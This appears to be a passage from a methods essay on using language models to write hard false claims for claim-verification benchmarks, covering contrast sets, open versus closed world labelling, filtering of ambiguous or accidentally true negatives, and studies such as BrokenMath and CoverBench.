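# Making hard false claims with language models for test sets, and removing those that are ambiguous or true

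## Contrast sets, and how a generated false claim can fail to be false

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether evidence supports a statement. Automated fact-checking depends on it, as do many tools that look for errors in language model output by splitting a summary or an answer into separate statements and checking each one against a source. Researchers use test sets to measure how well a system does this. Each item has a *claim*, the *evidence* for checking it, and a *gold label*, which is the answer counted as correct. The system being tested is called the *verifier*.

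False claims are harder to produce than true ones, since one can write a true claim by paraphrasing a sentence from the evidence. A *negative* is a test claim whose intended label is "false" or "not supported by the evidence", and a *hard negative* is one that looks plausible and that models often accept. People used to write negatives by hand. Language models now write many of them at a fraction of the cost, but some of these are ambiguous or true, and a verifier that judges such a claim correctly can be marked wrong.

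Claims altered by people can also fail to be false. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a test set of 185,445 claims about Wikipedia. Annotators drew claims from Wikipedia sentences and altered them by paraphrasing, negating, swapping an entity or relation for a similar or dissimilar one, or making the claim more general or more specific. Annotators who did not know the original sentence then labelled every claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info", so no altered claim was assumed to be false. The project excluded 6.63% of the claims as too vague or ambiguous, such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered". Separating the writing from the labelling kept errors low, with only four wrong labels among the 227 finished items that the team rechecked.

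### Pivots, edits and consistency

A test set can have correct labels and still measure the wrong thing. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where one sentence follows from the other, but often appear in pairs that contradict each other. A model can score well by learning this pattern, without using the sentences' meaning. The pattern comes from the annotators' habits, so new test items from the same annotators would have it too.

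Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed making small edits to a test item, the *pivot*, most of which change the correct answer. The pivot and its edited versions form a *contrast set*. In one of their examples, the pivot is a statement that two similarly coloured and similarly posed chow dogs are face to face in one image, which is true of the photographs beside it. Changing "chow dogs" to "cats", or "two" to "three", makes the statement false. Because the edits leave nearly all the wording intact, a model that relies on incidental wording tends to give the same answer to every version and gets some of them wrong.

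The formal definition needs a distance d between items and a small radius ε. The local decision boundary around a pivot x is the set of all pairs (x′, y′) with d(x, x′) < ε, where y′ is the correct label of x′. A contrast set C(x) is any sample from that set, normally chosen so that y′ differs from the pivot's label. Nobody has a satisfactory d for sentences, and Gardner and colleagues left both the distance and the sampling to expert judgement.

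*Consistency* is the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right. The published scores count the pivot as one of the items. Consistency is a much harsher measure than accuracy. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), which presents a contrast set for detecting misogyny in mixed Hindi and English text, gives the example of a model that gets one item in a pair right and so has 50% accuracy but zero consistency. The gap widens quickly with larger sets. If a model were right on 90% of items, independently of one another, it would get every item right in only about 66% of four-item sets. One wrong gold label is also enough to fail a model that answered the whole set correctly.

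Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten existing datasets. The editors were researchers who knew the datasets well, in most cases the people who had made them. An edit usually took one to three minutes, so that about a person-week of work yielded some 1,000 items, though sentence parsing needed around 15 minutes per item. They then ran a model at or near the best of its day on the original test and on the edited items. Five of the ten results:

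| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic over a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |

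The first two scores for DROP are F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping answers, and the others are accuracy. DROP's fall of 25.7 points is the largest of the ten and is the source of the "up to 25%" in the paper's summary.

To test whether the edited items were simply noisier, the researchers answered at least 100 original items and their edited counterparts in each of four datasets, with each person answering only items that somebody else had written. They scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items. I think this is good evidence against added noise in three of the four datasets. In the fourth, Quoref, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so some of the edited items may be bad. The researchers did not check DROP this way.

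The models in the table date from 2020 or earlier, but a newer model shows the same gap. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) reports that o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 84.3 on the DROP originals with a consistency of 53.5. A contrast set can expose a model's misunderstanding, but a high score cannot rule one out, because annotators cannot label every possible item near a pivot.

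### What an edit has to guarantee

Gardner and colleagues distinguish contrast sets from adversarial examples, which they resemble. A classic adversarial example changes the input so that the model's answer changes but the correct answer doesn't. Edits in a contrast set usually do change the correct answer, so the person making them has to know the new one. Gardner and colleagues also kept models out of the editing process, because a set built around one model's mistakes would be little use for measuring anything else.

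The contrast sets paper advises against automating the edits for the cases that matter most. Rules can swap words or paraphrase, but changing an item's label usually takes a model that can already do the task. For example, a rule can change "dogs" to "cats" in a sentence about photographs, but someone has to look at the photographs to know whether the new sentence is false. Each new PERSPECTRUM item took about three minutes of work. One annotator spent a minute negating the claim, and two others spent a minute each settling the label, so checking took about two thirds of the time.

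This warning probably matters less now for simple claims. Today's models can do many of the tasks in that table, and a model that nearly always judges simple claims correctly can presumably write and label simple negatives too. But test makers want claims that current models get wrong, and a model's labels are least reliable on those claims.

Having a model check its own items doesn't help much. A language model wrote the contrast set in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, and the same model, with the gold labels hidden, later gave all 416 items their intended labels. The paper counts this as independent validation of the labels. It does rule out careless slips, but a misunderstanding that shaped an item would probably shape the second reading too, so generated negatives need to be checked by someone or something other than the model that wrote them.

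Researchers in information retrieval, where the term "hard negative" is common, have faced a similar problem. To train a search system, they collect passages that do not answer a query, and the most instructive ones resemble the answer. According to the survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), searching for such passages also turns up some that are relevant but had not been labelled as such. One remedy is to rescore the passages with a slower, more accurate model and discard those that seem likely to be relevant. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) describes using language models to find the mislabelled passages and relabel them as relevant.

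Negative claims in claim verification usually change one conspicuous element, such as a number, a trend or a name. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) made harder ones by leaving the conspicuous part intact and using a reasoning graph to put the error in a less prominent part of the claim, such as a relation between several pieces of evidence. Human reviewers then removed ambiguous claims and claims that the evidence supported. An *ambiguous claim* is one on which careful readers can reach different verdicts from the same evidence. An *accidentally true claim* is one that was written to be false but is in fact true or supported.

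### Closed and open worlds

To judge whether a negative has failed, we need to define what counts as one. A claim is *supported* if the evidence establishes it, *contradicted* if the evidence rules it out, and *unsupported* if the evidence does neither. Everyone agrees that a contradicted claim is a negative, but whether an unsupported one counts depends on a convention from database theory.

Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) illustrates the *closed-world assumption* with an airline database that lists the flights that exist and the cities they connect. If no entry shows that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, one concludes that it does not. In general, the assumption adds "not P" to the database for every elementary fact P that the database does not prove. Under the *open-world assumption*, nothing is added, and a missing fact is unknown. Reiter also imagined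 four teachers, *a* to *d*, with records showing that *a* and *b* teach a student called B. If one asks who does not teach B, the closed-world answer is *c* and *d*, but the open-world answer is an empty list, because no record shows that anybody fails to teach B.

The closed reading assumes complete knowledge of the domain, as Reiter pointed out. An airline has complete knowledge of its own flights, but a newspaper article or journal abstract hardly ever covers its subject completely. Reiter also showed that the closed-world rule can produce a contradiction. If a database contains only "P(a) or P(b)", it proves neither half, so the rule adds the negation of both, which contradicts the original statement. The same problem can arise in claim checking. If a report states that a patient received either the drug or the placebo, then "the patient received the drug" and "the patient received the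 placebo" are both unsupported. Rejecting both as unsupported is harmless, but labelling both "false" is a mistake, because one of them is true.

Liu and colleagues carried the two assumptions over to claims. Let E be the evidence, and let the claim c assert the constraints c₁, …, cₙ, the separate things that all have to hold. Then:

- Closed world: accept c if, for every cᵢ, some part of E entails cᵢ. Otherwise reject.
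- Open world: reject c if some part of E entails "not c". Otherwise accept.

The closed-world rule requires checking every constraint, because it rejects a claim if any one lacks support. The open-world rule rejects a claim only if the check finds a contradiction. It is more lenient than Reiter's version, which leaves a missing fact unknown. Here the only answers are "accept" and "reject", and unknown cases are accepted.

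| What the evidence does | Closed world | Open world | With a third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | Accept | Accept | Supported |
| Contradicts the claim | Reject | Reject | Contradicted |
| Neither | Reject | Accept | Not enough information |

Only the bottom row changes, but real test sets contain many claims that belong in it. Thorne and colleagues discussed the claim "Shakira is Canadian", paired with a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer. They told FEVER's annotators to choose "not enough info" because a person can hold two citizenships, though many readers would call the claim refuted. *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark that brings several older datasets into one format, labels FEVER's supported claims "consistent" and all the rest "inconsistent". The Shakira claim would therefore be "not enough info" in FEVER and "inconsistent" in *TRUE*, even though the claim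 and evidence are the same.

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests whether models follow the open-world or closed-world convention when told which one applies. In one scenario, a service may go live if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. The record shows that it passed the tests but contains nothing about approval. The claim that the service may go live is therefore "unknown" in an open world and "false" in a closed world. The benchmark poses each of its 320 scenarios under an open-world rule, a closed-world rule, and a local version that treats only certain listed kinds of fact as complete. The gold label changes with the rule in 192 scenarios. Models got all three answers right in between 18% (Llama 4 Scout) and 99% (Llama 4 Maverick) of those 192. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 93.6% of all items correctly but got all three answers right in only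 77.4% of the 192 scenarios, and a fixed baseline with 90% overall accuracy did so in none.

These models had the rule in the prompt. If a test set doesn't include its rule, some of a verifier's "errors" on unsupported claims will come from assuming the wrong convention.

### False given this document, false in the world

Both conventions concern what follows from the evidence, and neither settles whether the claim is true. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, treat the label as a property of the claim and evidence together. Changing the evidence can therefore change the gold label, even though the claim and the facts stay the same. A claim can be true even when the given document doesn't settle it.

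Even "unsupported" labels therefore need to be checked. Qiu and colleagues collected 250 candidates for "not enough information" in which the evidence was close to the claim in topic or source but was insufficient according to the rule used to select it. Two annotators reviewed them and found that in 10.8% of cases the evidence did support or refute the claim, or the item was ambiguous or otherwise invalid.

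A language model writing negatives may draw on its own knowledge and add a detail that is correct but absent from the document. The resulting item is sound if the gold label means "not supported by this document", but mislabeled if the label means "false", because the claim is true.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a labeller applies the wrong one of these meanings. Under *reference faithfulness*, an answer fails if it contains any statement that the reference does not entail. Under *factual correctness*, it fails only if it contains a statement that the reference contradicts, or a specific, checkable statement that is untrue. An answer that gets the main point right and adds a true detail missing from the reference therefore fails the first criterion but passes the second.

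The experiment used 900 answers by three small models to questions with short reference answers. A human annotator labelled every answer for factual correctness, and seven language models then served as *LLM judges* in place of the human. GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 answers that the annotator had passed, about three quarters, when its instructions asked for faithfulness, but only 76 when they asked for factual correctness. For Claude Opus 4.7 the number fell only from 84 to 54, apparently because it already read the faithfulness instructions more leniently. The two sets of instructions also differed in structure, but a control experiment with GPT-5-mini showed that the improvement came from the criterion. The effect is large because the references are short, so almost any elaboration goes beyond them. I expect a smaller gap when the evidence is a full article.

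### One trial and four negatives

A small invented trial can produce every kind of failure. In the evidence, 30 of 60 patients improved on a drug and 20 of 60 improved on placebo. The pivot is "More patients improved on the drug than on placebo", which the evidence supports. A language model has written four negatives for it.

| Claim written as a negative | What the evidence does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
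| More improved on placebo | Contradicts it: 20 against 30 | Clearly false |
| The drug works better in women | Neither: no figures by sex | Unsupported, so a negative only in a closed world |
| Most patients responded to the drug | Depends on the reading | Ambiguous |
| At least a quarter of participants improved | Supports it: 50 of 120, or 42% | Accidentally true |

"More improved on placebo" is the kind of claim a test maker wants, because it is a negative under either assumption and anyone can confirm that by comparing two numbers.

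The claim about women is usable if the test set's stated rule is that verifiers should reject whatever the evidence does not support. Under an open-world assumption, verifiers should accept it or answer "unknown", depending on the labels available. The claim may also be true, since the trial report does not contradict it and a later study with separate figures for men and women might confirm it.

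"Most patients responded to the drug" looks narrowly false, since exactly half improved and "most" normally means more than half. A reader who equates responding with improving will call it contradicted. Another reader may know that many trials define "response" differently, for example as a change in a blood marker, which a patient can show without feeling any better. For that reader, the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Both readers have been careful, so a gold label would only reflect which reading the test maker shared. The claim is also ambiguous because "patients" might mean patients in general, not just the 60 in the trial.

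Slightly looser wording would also make the pivot debatable. "The drug is better than placebo" goes beyond the patient counts, and a standard two-sided test on these figures gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Some readers would accept the claim, and others would want a larger trial.

The accidentally true claim is the easiest failure to produce. Suppose the model started from the true claim "At least 40% of participants improved" and changed the number to make it false. Raising the figure to 50% would have worked. Lowering it gives "At least a quarter of participants improved", which is still true because it follows from the original. This edit looks just like a successful one, since it changes a single number to one that appears nowhere in the evidence. A verifier that adds 30 and 20, divides by 120 and correctly accepts the claim is marked wrong, while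 one that rejects the claim because it cannot find "a quarter" in the text is marked correct.

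## Writing false claims by prompting a language model

If the only instruction is to make a claim false, a language model can go wrong in two ways. It may write something so crude that a verifier can reject it without the evidence, or something that is still true, like the lowered percentage in the drug trial. Test makers therefore split the job into steps:

1. Choose a claim that the evidence supports.
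2. Name the kind of edit, such as swapping two names or removing a condition.
3. Ask for several candidates.
4. Discard the bad ones with further model calls.
5. Rewrite the rest so that they read like the true claims.

### Why bare instructions fail

In *SciClaimHunt*, Kumar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used Llama 2, a model from 2023, to build a large set of scientific claims. To get negatives, they gave the model a supported claim, eight examples and the instruction that negations "must be strong negations that are surely false". One negative in the dataset states that a method called AdaBERT "achieves inferior performance while significantly worsening the efficiency", with inference 12.7 to 29.3 times slower. Researchers seldom publish a method that is worse, slower and larger than the one it replaces, so a verifier could guess that the claim is false without reading the paper.

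Kumar and colleagues made other negatives by pairing a true claim with a different paper and labelling the claim refuted. But the other paper will rarely discuss the same subject, so the claim is normally unsupported rather than contradicted, and it is probably still true.

Many edits leave a claim true because the edited claim is compatible with the original, which happens easily with words like "some" and "may". Catalán Gris and Gerdes, in *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, distinguish contradictories, of which exactly one is true, from contraries, which can both be false but cannot both be true. If the original is true, its contradictory and its contraries are all false, so any of them can be used as a negative.

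| True original | Edited claim | Must the edited claim be false? |
|---|---|---|
| All the patients recovered | All the patients died | Yes |
| Most of the patients recovered | Most of the patients died | Yes |
| Some of the patients recovered | Some of the patients died | No, both can be true |
| The drug may cause headaches | The drug may not cause headaches | No, "may" allows both |

Vague claims are worse still, since it is unclear what would make them false. Catalán Gris and Gerdes tested GPT-5.2 on false versions of true statements from articles on syntax. One was that certain expressions in Spanish, English and German "appear related on a superficial level". GPT-5.2 generated a response that reasonably described the statement as too unspecific to falsify easily.

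### Naming the edit and filtering the results

Specifying the kind of edit in the prompt leaves the model less room for error. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) does this for PARCEL, a benchmark based on decisions of New York's highest court. A model first wrote 849 supported claims about 85 decisions, then distorted them with the full decision in the prompt. To contradict the decision, the model could swap a name for another in the same text, reverse the outcome, change a condition ("admissible if" becomes "admissible regardless of") or credit the majority's holding to a dissent. To go beyond the decision, it could add a precedent the court never cited, an argument the court never discussed, or a plausible detail missing from the decision, such as the trial judge's name.

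Each of these edits has an intended label, and a checker knows from the edit where to look. The label can still be wrong. For example, if a court relied on two statutes for the same point, swapping one for the other leaves the claim true.

Researchers therefore generate many candidates and filter them. Gill and colleagues asked a model for eight questions per passage and kept the first one that passed every filter. Each filter was a separate model call that checked one thing, such as whether the question needed no outside knowledge.

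A little algebra shows what filtering can achieve. Suppose that a share v of the candidates is valid, and that the filter passes valid candidates with probability s and invalid ones with probability f. The valid share among those that pass is then

vs / (vs + (1 − v)f).

One of Gill and colleagues' early prompts produced valid claims 37.5% of the time (v = 0.375). If a filter passed 90% of valid claims (s = 0.9) and 30% of invalid ones (f = 0.3), 64% of the claims that passed would be valid. Asking for eight candidates does not change that share, but it makes it very likely that at least one will pass. When a model filters its own claims, it may pass invalid ones as often as valid ones (f = s), and then filtering does not raise the valid share. A panel of LLM judges is one alternative to self-filtering.

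### Regenerating CondaQA and DROP

Gill and colleagues studied whether a model could replace the people who write difficult test items. They used two datasets of questions about Wikipedia passages: CondaQA, which tests the understanding of negation, and DROP, which tests counting and arithmetic. Although the items are questions rather than claims, and CondaQA's edits change the passage rather than the question, generating them is much like writing false claims because the model has to make a small change and determine how it affects the answer.

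CondaQA has three kinds of edit. A paraphrase edit rewords the negated statement without changing its meaning, an affirmative edit removes the negation, and a scope edit changes what the negation applies to. In one scope edit, a fire that had spared a man's guitar and car now spares only the car. For DROP, compositional edits add a reasoning step to the question, and temporal edits change the order or dates of events in the passage.

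The April 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo wrote all the new items. One of the researchers judged whether samples of these items followed the original annotation guidelines. The samples had 16 items each while the prompts were being revised, and the final sample was larger. The table gives the percentage judged valid.

| Items | First prompt, 16 items | Final prompt, 16 items | Final prompt, 100 or more |
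|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 18.7 | 81.2 | 72.8 |
| Paraphrase edits | 75.0 | 100.0 | 96.5 |
| Affirmative edits | 62.5 | 100.0 | 98.2 |
| Scope edits | 0.0 | 87.5 | 88.6 |
| DROP questions | 62.5 | 100.0 | 88.7 |
| Compositional edits | 12.5 | 81.2 | 65.0 |
| Temporal edits | 87.5 | 87.5 | 86.0 |

The first prompts for all edits except the compositional and temporal ones were based on the instructions for the original crowdworkers. These prompts failed completely for scope edits, and finding one that worked took ten rounds. The final prompt has the model identify what the negation applies to and write a question with that as the answer. The model then edits the sentence so that the answer changes but the negating word stays, and rewrites the passage to fit. The question gives a later filter something specific to check.

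Techniques that helped with one dataset did not always help with the other. Adding examples of nine kinds of reasoning raised the share of valid DROP questions from 43.8% to 75.0%, but a similar addition lowered the share of valid CondaQA questions from 81.2% to 37.5%.

Some scores fell noticeably in the larger sample, as expected, because the researchers had picked the prompts that did best on 16 items. A prompt that succeeds 83% of the time would get 16 out of 16 about one time in twenty.

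### Who decides that an item is valid

Gill and colleagues also asked 16 researchers in language processing to compare generated items with human-written ones, in random order. The author had accepted 27 of the 31 generated scope edits in this study (87.1%), but the annotators accepted only 20 (64.5%), including 19 that the author had accepted.

The annotators accepted only 61.3% of the human-written scope edits, so their judgments don't show that the generated edits were especially bad. They also preferred the generated edit slightly more often than the human-written one. The gap was reversed for compositional edits, of which the annotators accepted 78.1% and the author 53.1%. The *acceptance rate*, the share of generated items that validation keeps, evidently depends a good deal on who validates them.

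Gill and colleagues put the cost of generation at orders of magnitude below that of crowdsourcing, and the dollar amounts they report went to people. The comparison study cost $256. To establish the correct answers, they paid another 59 crowdworkers $1,744 for 1,242 answers, or about $1.40 each. Each item needed three answers, which cost a little over $4 in total, not counting the author's time. The researchers kept an item only if at least two of its answers agreed.

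### Were the generated items easier?

Gill and colleagues then ran five models on the surviving generated items and on human-written items. The samples were small, with 44 complete contrast sets in the generated CondaQA and 50 question pairs in the generated DROP.

| Model | CondaQA accuracy: human / generated | CondaQA consistency: human / generated | DROP F1: human / generated |
|---|---|---|---|
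| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 / 79.7 | 39.5 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 / 84.1 | 37.2 / 47.7 | 61.7 / 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 / 83.1 | 41.9 / 52.3 | 74.3 / 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 / 81.4 | 51.2 / 36.4 | 50.5 / 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 / 76.3 | 39.5 / 38.6 | 57.9 / 75.8 |

Most scores were higher on the generated items. Gill and colleagues conclude that the generated data was often valid but too easy, perhaps because it lacked the variety of human writing. The human-written CondaQA questions averaged 27 words and the generated ones 18.

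The DROP gap probably overstates how much easier the generated questions are than human-written ones. The human-written questions in this comparison came from DROP's contrast set and were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them but 83.1 on 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, close to its 84.8 on the generated ones. The generated questions had also passed the agreement filter, and removing ambiguous questions makes any set easier. CondaQA is better evidence because the models tested on its full development set scored about the same there as on the small sample.

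The two versions of CondaQA also ranked the models differently. Llama 3.3 had the highest consistency on the human-written sets and the lowest on the generated ones, but in these tests the model saw all the passages of a set in one chat. With a separate chat for each passage, Llama's consistency on the human-written sets fell from 51.2 to 27.9, and o3-mini led on both versions. GPT-4o still moved from last place to third. On DROP, the order of the five models by F1 was the same in both versions. Since a single CondaQA contrast set accounts for more than two points of consistency, the evidence that generated data changes rankings is fairly weak.

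A current model would presumably write more valid items than GPT-4-Turbo, which is now old, but those items would not necessarily be harder. The strongest models reached 97% accuracy on PARCEL, so in 2026 named edits and access to the full text were not enough to produce a difficult test. Invented but plausible citations caused the largest drop in performance. Demir and Canbaz did not compare their negatives with human-written ones, so their results don't show whether people would have done better.

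### Negatives that give themselves away

A false claim can also be easy to detect because its style reveals the label. In *SugarCrepe* (2023), Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues examined tests in which a model has to pick the true caption of an image over altered ones. Text-only models beat the best vision-language models of the time without seeing the image. Rules had produced many of the false captions, which were often ungrammatical or made little sense. Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write more fluent ones, then selected items so that the remaining cues favoured neither caption.

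Fluent false claims can still differ from true ones in length or form. In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) found this while building a benchmark of everyday claims about US Supreme Court rulings. A Qwen3 model wrote supported claims from expert summaries of 3,299 cases, and Gemma 3, a model from another family, removed those that did not follow from the summary. Gemma 3 then wrote a plausible but false counterpart to each claim, and had to do more than insert "not".

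These false claims averaged 212 characters, and many contained conditions such as "unless X occurs". Putta and colleagues worried that a model could recognise them by length or detail alone, so they then had a model rewrite each one as a short, general legal principle. This reduced the average to 108 characters. Their concern was reasonable, but the lengths alone do not show that any verifier used length to identify false claims. Liu and colleagues also controlled the style of the claims they built from a reasoning graph.

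Removing a condition when rewriting a false claim can make it true. For example, the invented claim "Police may search a car without a warrant unless the driver objects" is false in US law, because police generally need good reason to expect evidence in the car, and if they have it, the driver's objection does not matter. Shortened to "Police may search a car without a warrant", the claim is true in many situations. Claims rewritten as general principles are also more likely to match some other ruling among the thousands in the collection.

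The rewritten claims therefore need to be checked. In CaseFacts, two people reviewed the claims for the test set and accepted 177 of the 195 false ones. A lawyer who looked at 50 test claims found no problems. The human review did not cover the 2,732 false claims in the training set.

One can test for such cues by training a simple classifier on the claims without any evidence. Catalán Gris and Gerdes did this with 235 true statements about syntax and a false version of each. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the false versions under an instruction to avoid words like "no" and "not", and the researchers then reviewed them. The best classifier got 51.2% right, about the same as guessing.

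This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifiers had only 88 statements for both training and testing. The statements were also chosen so that negation words were equally common in true and false ones, which means the test could not have detected negation as a cue. It might have missed other cues too.

The same experiment shows how a verifier's bias towards rejecting statements can make negatives look easy. GPT-5.2 rejected 92.3% of the false statements but accepted only 52.0% of the true ones. A verifier that rejects everything would get every negative right, so the high score is weak evidence that the false statements were easy to recognise. When GPT-5.2 had to choose between a true statement and its false version, it was right about 80% of the time. Avoiding "not" did not make the negatives harder. GPT-5.2 rejected slightly fewer of the plain negations produced by a rule-based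 tool (89.0%). It had written some of the other false statements itself, which may have helped it to recognise them.

### Using models' own wrong answers

One can also collect false claims by asking a model questions and keeping its wrong answers, rather than asking it to write something false. *CoverBench* (Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues, 2024) draws on nine existing datasets with complex evidence, such as financial tables and contracts. Five of these contained only questions with correct answers, so the researchers put the questions to three models, including GPT-4o, and turned each wrong answer into a statement. Because a model made these mistakes, other models may well classify the statements as true.

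An answer counted as wrong only if it did not exactly match the dataset's answer and an LLM judge also found the two different. Jacovi and colleagues checked 100 of the judge's decisions and found no errors. But this procedure only shows that the two answers differ. If the dataset's answer is wrong and the model's is right, the claim meant to be false is true.

To find difficult items among roughly 7,000 candidates, they showed two models the claims without the evidence and favoured items that the models got wrong. This removes claims whose wording reveals their label. In the biomedical part, for instance, negation in a claim had come to predict the "false" label, and the selection removed that pattern. Showing the models the evidence and picking the items they still got wrong would have favoured mislabelled items.

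Jacovi and colleagues then read ten random items from each dataset and found at most one wrong label in each of those they kept. They dropped another dataset because too many of its labels were wrong. With only ten items, a dataset with a quarter of its labels wrong would show no errors about 6% of the time. The final benchmark had 733 items. The best model of 2024 scored 68.9 on a scale where guessing gives 50.

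### Corrupted theorems

Mathematics seems an ideal source of false claims, because a proof can settle whether a statement is false. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) collected more than 600 problems from 2025 competitions, with their solutions. They gave each problem and its solution to GPT-5-mini and asked for a plausible but demonstrably false version. They then asked other models to prove these versions, and counted how often the models produced a "proof" instead of noticing that the statement was false.

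Most of the alterations are easy to check against the original solution. One problem asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version asks for a proof that it has none. The original proof refutes the altered version, provided at least one such polynomial exists. Other alterations ask for a proof of a wrong numerical answer, or for a counterexample where none exists.

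A former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reviewed every altered problem, improving the wording of some and discarding others. A second member of the team then checked 100 of the problems. Two were trivial to refute, and one might have been true. Every model tested had tried to prove the possibly true one, and the benchmark had counted this against them.

After the release, three more statements turned out to be true or not provably false. GPT-5-mini had only rephrased the original in the first, and in the second it had weakened a bound, so the new claim followed from the old one, just as "at least a quarter" follows from "at least 40%". The third described a game whose ending condition had a second reading that made the claim trivially true. Petrov and colleagues removed all three, which left 501 problems. The error rate is low, but an expert who had the solutions at hand had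 missed these statements. GPT-5 did best of the models tested and still "proved" 28.5% of the false statements.

BrokenArXiv applies the idea to research mathematics, with new problems every month from recent papers. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), a model at first took true results from paper abstracts and altered them into claims that the papers' results disprove. Abstracts often omit technical conditions, so another model call looked for missing ones in the full paper. Human reviewers checked the problems before use, and again after models had answered, since the answers sometimes exposed an ambiguity.

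By August 2026 this version had become too easy, so the benchmark switched from altered theorems to claims that the source paper refutes, such as a conjecture it disproves. In one example, the model is asked to prove that there is a finite nonabelian group of odd order in which two random elements commute with probability 1/17. A careful mathematician could believe such a claim, and no language model had to invent it.

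Checking has also become more thorough. A second model call receives the full paper, derives its own refutation, and confirms that the paper supports both the earlier claim and its rejection. A person then reviews the result. The label now depends on the refuting paper being correct, which is less certain when the paper is only weeks old.

Answers score from 0, for claiming a proof, to 3, for stating that the claim is false. Admitting to not having a proof earns 2, so a model that always did this would score 66.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2% on the October 2026 edition, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%. In 168 responses on the August edition, GPT-6 Astra never claimed a false proof. It identified the claim as false in 77 responses and said that it could not prove the claim in the other 91.

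## Planting one error in a three-layer reasoning graph

Liu and colleagues used their reasoning graph to keep the prominent part of a claim true. They argue that test makers nearly always make that part false, so a verifier that checks only that part will look rigorous.

They worked from three existing test sets, all of which make false claims by editing true ones. In *NLI4CT* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023), clinical experts wrote true statements about breast cancer trials and then turned each into a false one of similar length and style. *SCITAB* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) took sentences about tables from computer science papers and prompted InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to reverse their meaning with as few edits as possible. Annotators then checked that the table refuted each edited sentence. In *SciVer* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), graduate students wrote claims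 about the charts, tables and text of papers and then inserted factual errors.

Recent models reject most of these ordinary negatives. GPT-5.4 rejected between 92.5% and 94.1% of them, depending on the test set, but it accepted only 55.9% to 80.2% of the true claims. A strict verifier that demands support for everything could produce this pattern, but so could one that looks for the most prominent assertion and rejects the claim unless the evidence clearly contains it.

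### Checking only the most prominent part

Under the closed-world rule, a verifier has to find support in the evidence E for every constraint that a claim c asserts. Liu and colleagues define the *salience* of a constraint as how directly E speaks to it without anyone having to combine separate pieces, such as sentences or table cells. The most salient constraint, c*, is in practice the claim's main statement. *Salient-constraint checking* is the shortcut of looking at c* alone:

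- Accept c if a single piece of E entails c*. Otherwise reject.

On this account, an ordinary negative has a piece of evidence that contradicts c* and, for every other constraint, a piece of evidence that entails it. By Proposition 1, full checking and the shortcut then give the same verdicts on both the negatives and the true claims. On a negative, both procedures find that c* fails and reject the claim. On a true claim, every constraint has support, including c*, so both accept. It is therefore impossible to tell from scores on such a test which procedure a verifier uses.

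To get different verdicts from the two procedures, a claim needs a constraint c* that a single piece of evidence entails and another constraint, cⱼ, that one or more pieces together contradict. Proposition 2 states that the shortcut accepts such a claim and full checking rejects it. The shortcut stops once it finds c* supported, while full checking goes on to cⱼ and finds it unsupported, because consistent evidence cannot support a constraint it contradicts.

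Proposition 1 needs an assumption that the paper does not state, which is that one piece of evidence is enough to support c* when c* is true. Without it, the two procedures can disagree on true claims, because full checking may combine pieces of evidence and the shortcut may use only one. For example, if the drug trial lists its two counts in separate rows, no single row entails that more patients improved on the drug than on placebo. The shortcut then rejects this true claim, while full checking accepts it.

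Of the three test sets, SciVer fits this condition best, because Liu and colleagues used only its "direct reasoning" claims about single charts, which need one piece of information. NLI4CT fits less well, because Jullien and colleagues asked for statements that require reading several rows of a trial report. Its statements have 7.74 relevant pieces of evidence on average, although this figure includes whole sections of the report for statements that something is absent.

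SciTab reports that 86% of 100 analysed claims took three or more reasoning steps. Looking up a cell counts as a step, so comparing two numbers already takes three. Of 60 refuted claims, 42% gave the wrong result for a calculation, which a reader can seldom see from one cell, and another 10% were partly right. Many of SciTab's ordinary negatives therefore require the verifier to combine evidence, and Proposition 1 describes that test set only loosely.

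### Three layers and one planted error

GPT-5-mini generated the hard negatives. It received a true claim with its evidence and first wrote a graph of true statements in three layers:

- Five *observations*, each recording something literally present in the evidence, such as a dose or a column heading. The prompt forbids arithmetic, comparison and inference in this layer.
- Three *context* nodes, each combining at least two observations into a relationship, such as an ordering or the limits of a comparison.
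- Three *interpretation* nodes, each combining at least two context nodes into a conclusion.

The context and interpretation nodes must not restate the claim. They are supposed to describe true circumstances around it, which a false claim can then misrepresent.

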